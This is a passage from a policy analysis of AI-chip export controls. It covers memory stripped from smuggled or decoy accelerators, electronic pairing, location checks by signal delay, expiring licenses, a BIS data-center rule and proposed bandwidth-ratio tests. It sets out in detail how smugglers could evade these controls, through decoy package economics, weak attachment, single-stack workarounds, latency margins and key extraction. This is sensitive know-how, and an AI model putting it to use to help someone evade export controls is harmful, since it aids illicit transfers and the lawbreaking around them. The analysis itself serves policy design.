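A laboratory could test an ordinary accelerator by trying to recover 60 stacks, the contents of ten packages with six stacks each. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, it could allow at most one working stack. With two, the result would narrowly miss that standard. (This treats the stacks as independent, although one mistake may ruin several in the same package, so a cautious laboratory would test more packages.)

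No such result has been published for a normal resin-sealed accelerator, so nobody outside the industry can say whether one would pass. The decoys would probably fail. Smugglers break even on them by recovering about 19% of the stacks, so if they are making money at the reported prices, they must be recovering more than that, even though many stacks crack or warp.

#### Applied to electronic pairing

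Sixty attempts would be a poor test of pairing, because the team might fail all 60 and then, on the next attempt, find a flaw that unlocks every stack of that design. An attacker has to repeat physical removal successfully for each stack, but may need to break a badly designed lock only once.

Testers should therefore give a team a fixed sum to attack the design, then measure how much each further stack costs to unlock. Suppose the attack costs $5 million and yields a general method. Spreading that cost over 1,000 stacks adds $5,000 to each, which makes the business unprofitable, but spreading it over the 320,000 stacks in Epoch AI's smuggling scenario for 2026 adds only about $16 to each.

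If every stack has its own key and the team must extract each one separately in a laboratory, the cost per key stays high however many stacks the team has. A pairing system should pass testing only if it meets this requirement. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, provides a precedent for such testing, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adapting it to AI hardware.

### The decoy maker chooses the attachment

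The most serious objection to relying on permanent attachment is that whoever packages the chip decides how to attach the memory. Nvidia could use the strongest method available, but a smuggler who arranges his own chip packaging can ask for weak solder and no resin.

The economics further weaken the case for making memory harder to remove. Stronger attachment would protect working accelerators like the H200, which hardly anyone wants to strip, and would do nothing about decoys. It would still help with broken accelerators and with those that combine a weak processor with good memory, like the H20.

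Memory makers could enforce the pairing. A smuggler can choose his own packaging plant, but he has to use memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. If they sold every stack locked and each stack could be paired only once, a smuggler could still buy memory and pair it with decoy processors. But after the workshop removed the memory, it would work only with those decoys.

The weakness in this reply is that the smuggler also designs the decoy. If he knows the key inside it, a buyer could put the same key into other processors and use the recovered stacks with them. The memory maker would therefore have to control the processor's half of the secret as well. It could supply a security circuit that the designer includes but can't read, or accept only processors whose security circuit comes from a trusted supplier. That goes against the approach of Tashdid and Farheen, who criticize existing schemes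 for assuming a trusted company at the assembly stage. Here the company that assembles the package and the company that designs the processor may both be adversaries.

Somebody would also have to decide which designers may have the circuit. A memory maker that could recognize a decoy at this point could refuse to sell the memory, which would require no new hardware. Pairing still limits the damage when this screening fails, because a decoy that gets through carries memory nobody else can use.

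Pairing would take years to have much effect. O'Gara and colleagues warn that mechanisms requiring major changes to AI hardware could need several years to reach production. Today's HBM3E has no lock, and existing stacks would stay usable. The three memory makers would also have to act together, or smugglers would buy from whichever one still sold unlocked stacks. NVHBM doesn't solve this problem because, an industry source told 郑, memory makers will keep selling standard HBM alongside it.

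### Yield, repair and recycling

Each extra packaging step could ruin an expensive product. If pairing permanently failed for one stack in a thousand, about 0.8% of packages with eight stacks would be lost. That is a small share, but Epoch AI notes that each failed package costs more as packages grow. Makers could limit the loss by pairing only after a package has passed its other tests.

Permanent attachment would probably have only a modest effect on repair at first. HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures in data from large cloud companies, according to Patel and colleagues, but resin already makes the memory difficult to replace, and operators generally swap the whole accelerator. The fuses in a stack also allow some faulty cells to be repaired in place. Permanent attachment would mostly hurt independent repair shops, especially if they have learned to replace individual stacks.

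Losing the ability to recycle memory from failed accelerators could matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. If each had eight stacks of HBM, 5% failed in a year and half of those still had good memory, the scrap would contain about 1.2 million good stacks. Nobody seems to recycle HBM openly on a large scale, but current prices might make it worthwhile.

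Legitimate recyclers and smugglers remove memory from a package in the same way, so a physical barrier that stops one also stops the other. Pairing could be more selective if the memory maker released stacks from dead accelerators for approved recyclers. The pairing would then have to be reversible, which rules out the one-time fuse. Smugglers would also have a reason to steal the release codes or bribe someone who has them.

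## How affixed memory compares with location checks and other controls on the chip

Affixing memory keeps an accelerator's parts together. It doesn't show a regulator where the accelerator is or limit what the owner does with it, so an H200 with perfectly affixed memory works as well in Shanghai as in Texas. Debates about controls built into chips often conflate these three aims, although each needs its own mechanism.

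The best-known US smuggling prosecutions concern whole servers. On October 1, 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California, who allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). A location check could reveal the move much sooner.

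### Checking location by signal delay

The usual proposal is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server in a known place. O'Gara and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number over an encrypted connection and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that its owner can't read, and returns the result.
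3. The server stops timing and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server converts the delay into a distance.
5. Servers in other places do the same, and the verifier works out where the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

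If a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so the chip is in neither place. If the round trip takes 25 milliseconds, the maximum is 2,500 kilometers and the verifier can no longer rule out China, though the chip may still be in Johor on a slow connection.

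A cautious verifier would also allow for signals faster than those in fiber. Radio covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which raises the maximum distance for a 6-millisecond reply to 900 kilometers. No signal can travel faster than that, so an owner can make a chip look farther away than it is but not closer than this limit allows.

#### Sources of error

Internet traffic seldom takes the straightest path, and congestion slows it. A chip's reply also passes through the owner's operating system and network card, which add more delay. These delays make even chips that haven't been smuggled look farther away than they are. The verifier can avoid false alarms by accepting slower replies, but every extra millisecond lets a smuggler place a chip about 100 kilometers farther away without detection. A chip in China with a fast private fiber line could then pass for a chip in Malaysia with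 a poor connection.

Variation in internet delays matters more for location checks near a restricted country's border. A verifier in Singapore has well over 10 milliseconds to spare. Hanoi is about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, which leaves a margin of about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary variation in delays could easily exceed that. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links for chips this close to a restricted country.

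Rajaraman and colleagues try to reduce the variation by putting a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package, so that the reply bypasses the owner's computer. In their simulations, ordinary 5G was far too variable for this, with honest round trips taking from about 27 to 57 milliseconds. With a low-latency version of 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the slowest acceptable one fell to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 260 kilometers of fiber, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometers away.

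The improvement is impressive, but the simulated cell served only one chip and carried no other traffic. A real cell might serve thousands of chips. Each approved site would also need its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier or other neutral operator.

#### Chips that are switched off

A chip can respond to a delay-based location check only when it has power and a connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that these checks therefore give little visibility during shipping and storage. Any of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November that were still boxed could not have responded.

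Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as high. They recommend it as a cheap first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Inspections can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who had allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The location check requires a chip to sign a random number with its own key, which a dummy server without that chip would be very unlikely to manage.

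### Memory that has left the processor

A location check covers only the processor, which holds the key. A loose stack of HBM has no network connection and no way to sign a reply. Once someone mounts it in a Huawei accelerator, it exchanges data only with Huawei's processor, and Huawei has no reason to make that processor report it.

A data center in Malaysia might have 1,000 H200s that all pass their location checks. If 50 stopped responding over a year, the owner could say they had failed, which would be believable at a 5% annual failure rate. The verifier couldn't tell whether they were waiting for repair or had been sent to a workshop in Shenzhen. Those 50 chips would contain 300 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If half the stacks survived removal and fitted the new package, they would be enough for 37 Ascend 950DTs.

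At recent prices, an owner would lose money by stripping working H200s for their memory, so the chips most at risk are those that really have failed, which no location check can locate.

A processor stripped of its HBM might still pass a location check if the circuit that signs its replies can start without the memory. The owner could then leave the processor plugged in at the approved site and sell the memory. To detect this, a designer could have the processor read each stack's identification code and include the codes in its signed reply. The verifier would then notice missing or substituted memory, though it still wouldn't know where the original had gone.

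Physical checks are better at detecting missing memory. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which require an owner to send back selected chips at short notice. They intend these requests to test location, but an auditor inspecting a returned accelerator would also see whether its memory was there. Requiring owners to return failed accelerators would cover the most likely source of recovered stacks, apart from decoys.

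### Licenses that expire

A regulator can also limit what a chip does, wherever it is. Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, the chip needs a digital license to run at full speed. This license is a file that the chip reads, not an export license, and it authorizes a fixed amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new license.

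The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy. James Petrie, one of O'Gara's coauthors, prefers clock cycles because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. A chip that runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second completes about 4.7 million billion cycles in 30 days, so a monthly license would authorize roughly that number.

Three features stop the owner from cheating with the license file. The issuer signs each license, and the chip checks the signature using data stored in memory that nobody can change. Each license names one chip, so the owner can't copy it to others. The licenses carry rising serial numbers, and the chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it used. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra functions on certain chips.

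An offline license doesn't require the chip to be online, so it suits data centers that stay disconnected for security. But the license works equally well in any country, so a front company in Malaysia could collect new licenses every month and email them to China, unless the issuer asked for evidence of where the chips were.

Rajaraman and colleagues combine location checks with short permits, or leases. Their chip receives a lease each time it passes a check and pauses when the lease lapses. An earlier design, PowerCATS, timed signals over the power line and destroyed the chip's key after a failed check. Some replies from chips in permitted locations will always arrive late, so such a design would eventually disable honest owners' chips.

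With leases, a late reply does little harm to an honest owner. The verifier raises an alarm only if a chip misses at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. If honest chips miss one check in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a million for each set of 1,000 checks. With 100,000 chips, each checked once a minute, there would be around 50 false alarms a year. This estimate is based on independent misses, but network congestion tends to delay many replies in a row, so the real number would probably be higher.

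#### What a locked processor does to the price of memory

Expiring licenses could make memory recovery more common. When a smuggled H200's license runs out, the buyer can no longer use the processor, but the six memory stacks still work and can be sold. The chip is then economically much the same as an H200 with a dead processor, which is worth stripping if about a fifth of the stacks survive removal.

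The buyer would still lose money overall, so nobody would smuggle H200s just for their memory. But a regulator who introduces expiring licenses has more reason to want the memory affixed, because expired licenses will leave more accelerators with no valuable part except their memory.

A designer could in principle put the license check in the base die of each stack, so that the memory would also stop working if the license was not renewed. This would extend electronic pairing.

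### Limits on linking chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so a limit on how many chips can work together restricts training more than it restricts everyday use. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this limit. In a "fixed set", the maker groups chips at the start, with fast links inside the group and slow links to anything outside. With an "adjustable cap", each chip identifies its neighbors by cryptographic keys and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator can change later.

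The cap differs from the slower links on Nvidia's A800, which had a fixed speed but let buyers connect as many chips as they liked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could allow network-limited chips into countries where they would not allow normal ones.

Owners can get around such a limit by routing data through the server's ordinary processor, which is slower but may be good enough. They can also split a training run between groups of chips that look separate and pass only averaged results between them. A few tampered chips could carry that traffic, whereas the owner would have to defeat most other controls on every chip. The limit becomes less useful as methods for training over slow connections improve.

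A cap of eight chips per group would also have little effect on running models. Eight H200s hold about 1,100 GB of memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights and some room for users' conversations. The owner could still run that model for customers on as many separate groups of eight as he could afford. Like the license, the cap is in the processor, so it wouldn't apply to memory removed and used with a different processor.

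### Four threats

The table shows how each control, if it works as designed, would affect four ways a Chinese company might obtain computing power or memory that the US wants to withhold.

| Control | Whole chip moved abroad | Chip taken apart | Decoy package | Remote rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently affixed memory | No effect | Prevents reuse of the memory | No effect, unless memory makers lock the stacks | No effect |
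| Location check | Reveals the move once the chip is online | Shows at most that the processor has gone silent | No effect | No effect |
| Expiring license | Stops the chip when the license runs out | Stops the processor but not the memory | No effect | Helps only if the issuer knows who is renting |
| Limit on linked chips | Makes large training runs harder | No effect on the memory | No effect | Limits the cluster a customer can rent |

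Every control on the processor fails against decoys, because the smuggler designs the processor himself and makes it too weak to fall under the rules that might require a location check. Even if a law did require one, he could comply, because he discards the processor in China after removing the memory, so its reported location wouldn't matter to him.

Affixed memory and location checks prevent almost entirely different things, so neither can replace the other. If a government could have only one for an accelerator like the H200, the location check would be the better choice, because buyers want intact H200s. The better choice is less obvious for a chip with a weak processor and good memory.

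#### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A chip that a Chinese company rents over the internet passes every location check because it never moves. A limit on linked chips would restrict that customer, but also every other user of the data center. US policy on rental has therefore relied on legal rules.

BIS's interim rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals about 760 H200s or 220 B300s.

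According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that share work over a network count as one for this purpose. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The public can comment until January 19.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many US-owned buyers. This affects both rented chips and whole chips that smugglers send through those countries.

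Enforcement depends largely on what exporters know about data centers' customers, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, and they rate these audits as moderately effective. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious use to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

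If the rule makes renting harder, some Chinese companies will presumably want more hardware in China. That could raise the price of smuggled memory.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of check on exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In December 2026 its supporters attached it to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators released the text on December 8, and as of December 9 neither chamber had held its final vote, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Bloomberg expected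 Congress to pass the export controls within days.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to any tracking of chips, although people often call it a chip-tracking bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be hardware, software or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. The strictest option would make a chip signal its location when it comes online.

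Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections aren't necessarily random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and the Super Micro case suggests that these preparations can be elaborate.

The March text also does little about removable memory. It provides for verifying whether "the product" has been illegally diverted, and "the product" most naturally means the whole accelerator. It limits the department to "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so officials would struggle to require electronic pairing, which doesn't exist yet. Of the options, inspections are most likely to reveal an accelerator stripped of its memory, if the inspectors look inside.

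#### What Nvidia says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." He said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

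In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Rajaraman and colleagues explain that it probably couldn't on its own, because customers install it by choice and can remove it. It would still help an honest company prove where its chips are.

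Estimates vary on how long a more secure version would take. Avellar and Grunewald include delay-based checks among methods that could work within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to four years, with fairly low precision expected from the checks. The longer estimate is for agreements between rival states, which would need stronger protection than a check on ordinary customers. Both estimates rest mostly on judgment, because no one seems to have published results from a field pilot on AI accelerators or from a serious attempt to break one of these systems.

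### Objections to controls on the processor

#### New points of attack

A system that can switch chips off is a valuable target for hackers. If they stole the issuer's signing key, they could make unlimited licenses. They might also stop every chip whose license needed renewing by knocking the issuer offline for long enough. Location servers could also be attacked, by overloading them or interfering with their clocks.

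Designers can use many servers to make a location check harder to disrupt, and longer licenses to give owners more time before a failure shuts down their chips. A check that only reports a chip's location, without being able to disable it, can't cause a shutdown. But it also can't stop a smuggled chip from working, so a government has to choose how much risk of a shutdown to accept.

#### Privacy

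CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, notes that measuring the delay in a simple exchange of messages can show that a chip is outside China without revealing its precise position or anything about its work. Licenses reveal somewhat more, because the issuer learns roughly how much computing each owner does. O'Gara and colleagues also worry about the concentration of power if one authority can see and restrict everyone's chips. Technical design can reduce the data that leaves a chip, but deciding who holds that authority is a political question.

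#### Hidden switches

Foreign buyers may suspect that a chip with a location check also has undisclosed functions. In July 2025, before any law required location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its security chief, David Reber, then argued publicly against building any kind of kill switch into chips.

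Beijing had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, so the complaint may not have been entirely sincere. But the worry has a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. CNAS calls the chip's security and privacy flaws severe. An open design that outside experts could inspect would address some of this suspicion, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that assumes the finished chip differs from the published design.

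A clear advantage of affixed memory is that nobody can use resin and copper bonds to disable a chip remotely, because they send no messages and accept no commands. Electronic pairing is closer to a remote off switch because it contains a lock, but the lock responds only to the processor beside it and needs no outside connection after the factory sets it.

#### Lost sales

American chip makers fear that buyers will turn to competitors whose chips have no such controls. In China, the controls may not reduce American sales much more than Beijing's own policies already do. Elsewhere, they could raise or lower sales. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told Congress that better verification would raise sales and speed up export approvals, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an NBC report. The three companies make location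 technology and acknowledged that they would profit.

Their argument still has some force after November's rule. A buyer in Malaysia now needs a US license largely because some chips sent to Malaysia end up in China. If that buyer could prove where its chips were, officials would have less reason to delay the sale. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about extending controls to more countries. Any reduction in delays depends on BIS relaxing its rules in return, which the committee's bill doesn't seem to guarantee.

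#### An owner with time and tools

The most serious weakness of these mechanisms is that nobody has shown they can withstand an owner determined to break them. CNAS notes that makers of commercial chips don't usually design their security features to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware is probably too weak for this purpose. Rajaraman and colleagues assume a tamper-resistant package. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the microscopes and ion beams attackers use to study and alter chips are getting cheaper.

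Extracting a chip's key could also be more profitable than recovering memory. A smuggler who bought H200s outside China for $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer B300, and resold them in China at October's server prices could spend more than $60,000 per chip on extracting the key and still break even. The break-even limit for a stack of memory recovered from a decoy was about $3,250. A lock that is too expensive to break for one stack might therefore be worth breaking for a whole accelerator.

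## How export rules could deal with removable memory

No control built into a processor can stop a decoy, so any remedy has to come from the export rules or from the companies that make and ship the packages. The gap was visible before BIS wrote its HBM rule. In July 2024, Central Maine's *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024), a Bloomberg story, said it was unclear whether memory bundled with accelerators could still go to China under the planned curbs.

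Two researchers have proposed warnings to packaging companies, and members of Congress have proposed a limit on memory bandwidth and rewards for whistleblowers. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a numerical dominant-function test, industry-wide tracking of memory stacks, or making non-removable memory a condition of export. Those three ideas are inferences from existing rules.

### Warnings to packaging companies

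Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula argued in AI Frontiers in February 2026 that BIS should issue "red flag" warnings to chipmakers, packaging companies and other vendors. The warnings would cover orders in which advanced HBM is attached loosely enough to be removed after export.

In export control, a red flag is a sign that an order may be illegal. BIS expects an exporter who sees one to look into it before shipping. Red flags matter for decoys because the legal case against a supplier often depends on what it knew. A plant that has read a warning about weak solder and then accepts an order for HBM with weak solder and no resin will struggle to claim that it suspected nothing.

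BIS could add other warning signs, such as a processor that can use only a small part of its memory's bandwidth, or a design firm that has no software for its chip and can't name a customer.

The agency could publish such guidance within weeks, since it wouldn't need a new regulation. But a smuggler who knows the chip industry can adapt by ordering normal resin and accepting more breakage, which he can afford as long as about a fifth of the stacks survive. He can also move to a smaller plant that checks its customers less carefully.

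### A sharper dominant-function test

BIS has never defined "dominant function". TechRadar argued that a package valued almost entirely for its memory can hardly qualify as a processor, but a packaging plant needs a test it can calculate.

One candidate is memory bandwidth divided by TPP. The table gives this ratio for some real chips and for three versions of a decoy with eight stacks of HBM3E. Fujitsu's A64FX is the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, and AMD's Alveo U280 is a data-center card built around a reprogrammable chip. The figures for both come from their makers' specifications.

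| Package | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | GB/s per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8,000 | 54,000 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,800 | 15,832 | 0.30 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 2,368 | 1.7 |
| AMD Alveo U280 | 460 | 196 | 2.3 |
| Fujitsu A64FX | 1,024 | 216 | 4.7 |
| Decoy just below the lowest TPP threshold | 9,400 | 1,590 | 5.9 |
| Improved decoy | 9,400 | 150 | 63 |
| Crude decoy | 9,400 | 8 | 1,175 |

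The crude decoy has about 700 times as much bandwidth per unit of TPP as the H20, so almost any threshold would catch it.

#### Where the line could go

The most defensible threshold comes from the arithmetic of language models. When a chip generates text for a single user, it reads each weight once and does one multiply-accumulate operation with it. If the memory supplies B gigabytes per second and each weight is b bits long, the chip receives 8B ÷ b billion weights per second. The TPP it needs to keep up is

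2 × (8B ÷ 1,000b) × b = 0.016B

The bit length of the weights cancels out, so the result is the same for 4-bit and 16-bit models. One unit of TPP can process weights read from memory at 62.5 GB/s. A processor with more bandwidth than that per unit of TPP can't use all of it, even for the least compute-intensive kind of text generation, and the exporter would have to explain what the extra memory is for.

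A smuggler could get under this threshold cheaply, though, because he would need a TPP of only about 150 for eight stacks.

A threshold of 4 would be much harder to meet. With eight stacks of HBM3E, the processor would need a TPP of 2,350. The existing processor controls apply at that level unless performance density is below 3.2. Staying below 3.2 would require a die of at least 734 square millimeters, nearly as large as the H20's, so the smuggler would have to build a chip roughly equivalent to the H20.

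He could get around this by using fewer stacks. Five stacks supply about 5,890 GB/s and need a TPP of 1,473, which is below the lowest processor threshold regardless of performance density. At the H200's performance density, the die would measure only 76 square millimeters.

Such a chip would be cheap to manufacture but expensive to design. Suppose the design cost $30 million and each package cost another $4,500, based on the earlier decoy's assumptions of $500 per stack and $2,000 for everything else. If half the stacks survived and sold for $4,000 each, a package would bring in $10,000. The smuggler would have to strip about 5,500 packages to break even. That would probably deter a small trader, but a large operation with patient investors could afford it.

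He would also need a foundry to make a fairly advanced chip. A US rule from January 2025 broadly requires foundries to presume that a chip made on a 16-nanometer or finer process is a controlled processor unless an approved company vouches for it. In August 2026 a member of Congress asked the government to enforce that rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The decoy die in the 2025 allegation was 16-nanometer, so enforcement could matter here.

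#### Legitimate products on the wrong side

At a threshold of 4, the test would wrongly treat the A64FX, a supercomputer processor, as a memory product. A threshold of 2 would also cover the Alveo U280. Both use HBM2, and BIS could exclude them by applying the test only to memory with a bandwidth density above 3.3, the limit it already uses in License Exception HBM.

Network processors are a harder problem. Some of the chips in large routers use HBM to hold outgoing data packets. They do very little multiply-accumulate arithmetic, so their TPP is close to zero and their ratio of memory to TPP is enormous. BIS would have to exempt them, but if it exempted the whole category, smugglers would start designing decoy network chips. It would do better to approve individual products after checking that they have real customers.

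Inference chips may also approach the threshold. TechRadar describes Microsoft's Maia 300 as trading computing power for 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. A designer who went further in that direction could have sound commercial reasons to build a chip well above the H20's ratio.

A low ratio shouldn't prove that a package is a processor, either. An HBM3E stack whose base die performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a ratio of 2.9 and would count as a processor under a threshold of 4, although buyers would want it mainly as memory. BIS could avoid this by presuming that a package with a high ratio is memory unless the exporter shows otherwise, and by making no presumption about a package with a low ratio.

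The agency would also need to measure TPP and memory bandwidth in ways that smugglers couldn't manipulate. Otherwise a smuggler could advertise a TPP that the chip never reaches, or connect the memory through slow circuits to make the package's bandwidth look small. The test should use the stack's rated bandwidth, because the memory would still run at full speed in its next package.

### A bandwidth limit for every package

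The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) comes closest to a published limit on packaged memory. As Senator Jim Banks introduced it in April, the bill would require a license to send China any data-center chip with total DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, regardless of its processing power. Chips with fast external links would also need a license.

The Senate Banking Committee's text of an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, has the same figure. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* points out that thresholds like this would cover the H20 despite its low TPP.

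In principle, the limit would also cover an eight-stack decoy. But a single stack of HBM3E supplies only 1,178 GB/s, so a smuggler could stay under it by putting one stack in each package. If everything except the memory cost $1,000 per package, the smuggler would need to recover 38% of the stacks to break even, compared with 19% for the eight-stack version. The profit would shrink but might not disappear. This workaround would fail with HBM4, because one stack supplies about 2,000 GB/s.

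The April text also excludes central processing units and chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Stan describes the smuggler's processors as too weak for any data center to buy, so the smuggler could truthfully say he didn't design them for one. He could also build a slow central processing unit. The bill defines TPP by reference to the existing rules but doesn't define total DRAM bandwidth, which again leaves a loophole for slow wiring.

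These exclusions make sense for gaming cards and ordinary server processors, and Congress didn't write the bill with decoys in mind. Limiting them to products without modern HBM would serve the same purpose with less risk.

The bill's wording may have changed since April. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the bill would write the January 2026 policy on the H200 into law. Whether packaged memory counts on its own would depend on the version that reached the final defense bill, and press reports have focused on that version's ban on Blackwell-class chips.

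### Non-removable memory as a condition

BIS could require that the memory in an exported package be impossible to recover at a worthwhile cost.

The simplest option would be a license condition. Under the January 2026 policy, an American laboratory already tests a sample of chips such as the H200 before they go to China, and BIS could have the laboratory try to remove the memory too. This would be easy to administer but nearly useless, because decoys don't need a license and hardly anyone wants to strip a working H200 for its memory.

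The condition would affect decoys only if BIS attached it to the exclusion for co-packaged chips. A package with modern HBM would then count as a processor only if it had passed a removal test; otherwise, its memory would stay under the HBM control. This would use the idea of permanent attachment for nearly the opposite of its present purpose.

A removal test on ten packages would destroy them, which at $40,000 each would cost $400,000 per design. That is trivial for Nvidia but a lot for a start-up that wants to sell a few hundred chips. A smuggler could also submit well-sealed samples and then use weak solder in production, so inspectors would have to take packages from actual shipments, most of them in Asia.

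The bigger difficulty is that nobody has published removal tests on ordinary accelerators. If Nvidia's normal packages failed such tests, BIS would have to either block products it had decided to allow or set a standard so loose that a decoy might pass. BIS should at least commission the tests before writing such a rule, and the results would be useful even if it never wrote one.

### Following each stack

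BIS already requires a count of stacks under License Exception HBM, but only for old memory that companies send to packaging plants in China. It could extend this recordkeeping to all advanced HBM. The memory maker would record the identification codes of the stacks it sold, the packaging plant would record which stacks went into each package, and the exporter would record who bought the package.

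An ordinary database can handle the records. At eight stacks per accelerator, Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 5.9 million accelerators would use about 47 million stacks.

A decoy would still look normal in such a system, at least if packages were checked one at a time. Suppose a design firm buys eight memory stacks, a plant mounts all eight, and a company in Hong Kong receives the package. The count is correct at every step because the memory is removed only after delivery.

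The records would be more useful for spotting patterns, such as a small firm whose memory orders grew quickly while no data center seemed to use its chips. Investigators who found a Korean stack in a Huawei accelerator could also look up its first buyer without asking the memory maker.

Memory makers and accelerator designers would dislike giving the US government a full record of who buys what, because it would reveal their customers' production plans. An independent auditor could hold the records and release them only for a specific investigation, but somebody would have to pay the auditor and the memory makers would have to trust it.

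### Penalties and rewards for informants

The people most likely to know about decoys work at packaging plants, distributors and small design firms in Asia. AI Frontiers recommends investigating whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly supplied HBM in lightly assembled products, punishing any that did, and paying people who report such schemes.

Congress has been moving slowly toward the last of these. In July 2025 a Senate panel asked the Commerce Department to report on how a whistleblower program might work (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). In May 2026 the Senate took up a bill to create one and passed it (Congressional Record, 2026).

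Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an informant would receive between 10% and 30% of any fine the government collected because of the tip. People who aren't U.S. citizens would qualify, which is essential for catching this kind of smuggling. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer but might have to identify themselves to be paid. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation.

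If BIS collected $10 million from a packaging company, the informant would get $1 million to $3 million. For a technician in Taiwan or Malaysia, that could be several decades' pay.

But a tip can earn a reward only if there is someone to fine, because the bill calculates awards only from fines, even though the program would also cover tips that lead the government to seize property. A design firm that exists mainly to order memory may have few assets within reach of a US court, and one of the smugglers in the November account was already planning to sell most of his stake. Packaging companies and distributors have more money, but they may not have known about the plan. Red-flag guidance would make the rewards more valuable because it would make it easier to prove that these companies knew.

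The bill's protections are also weaker abroad. An American fired for reporting could sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay, but a worker in Penang would probably struggle to use that right against a Malaysian employer. An informant there who copied confidential documents might also break local law.

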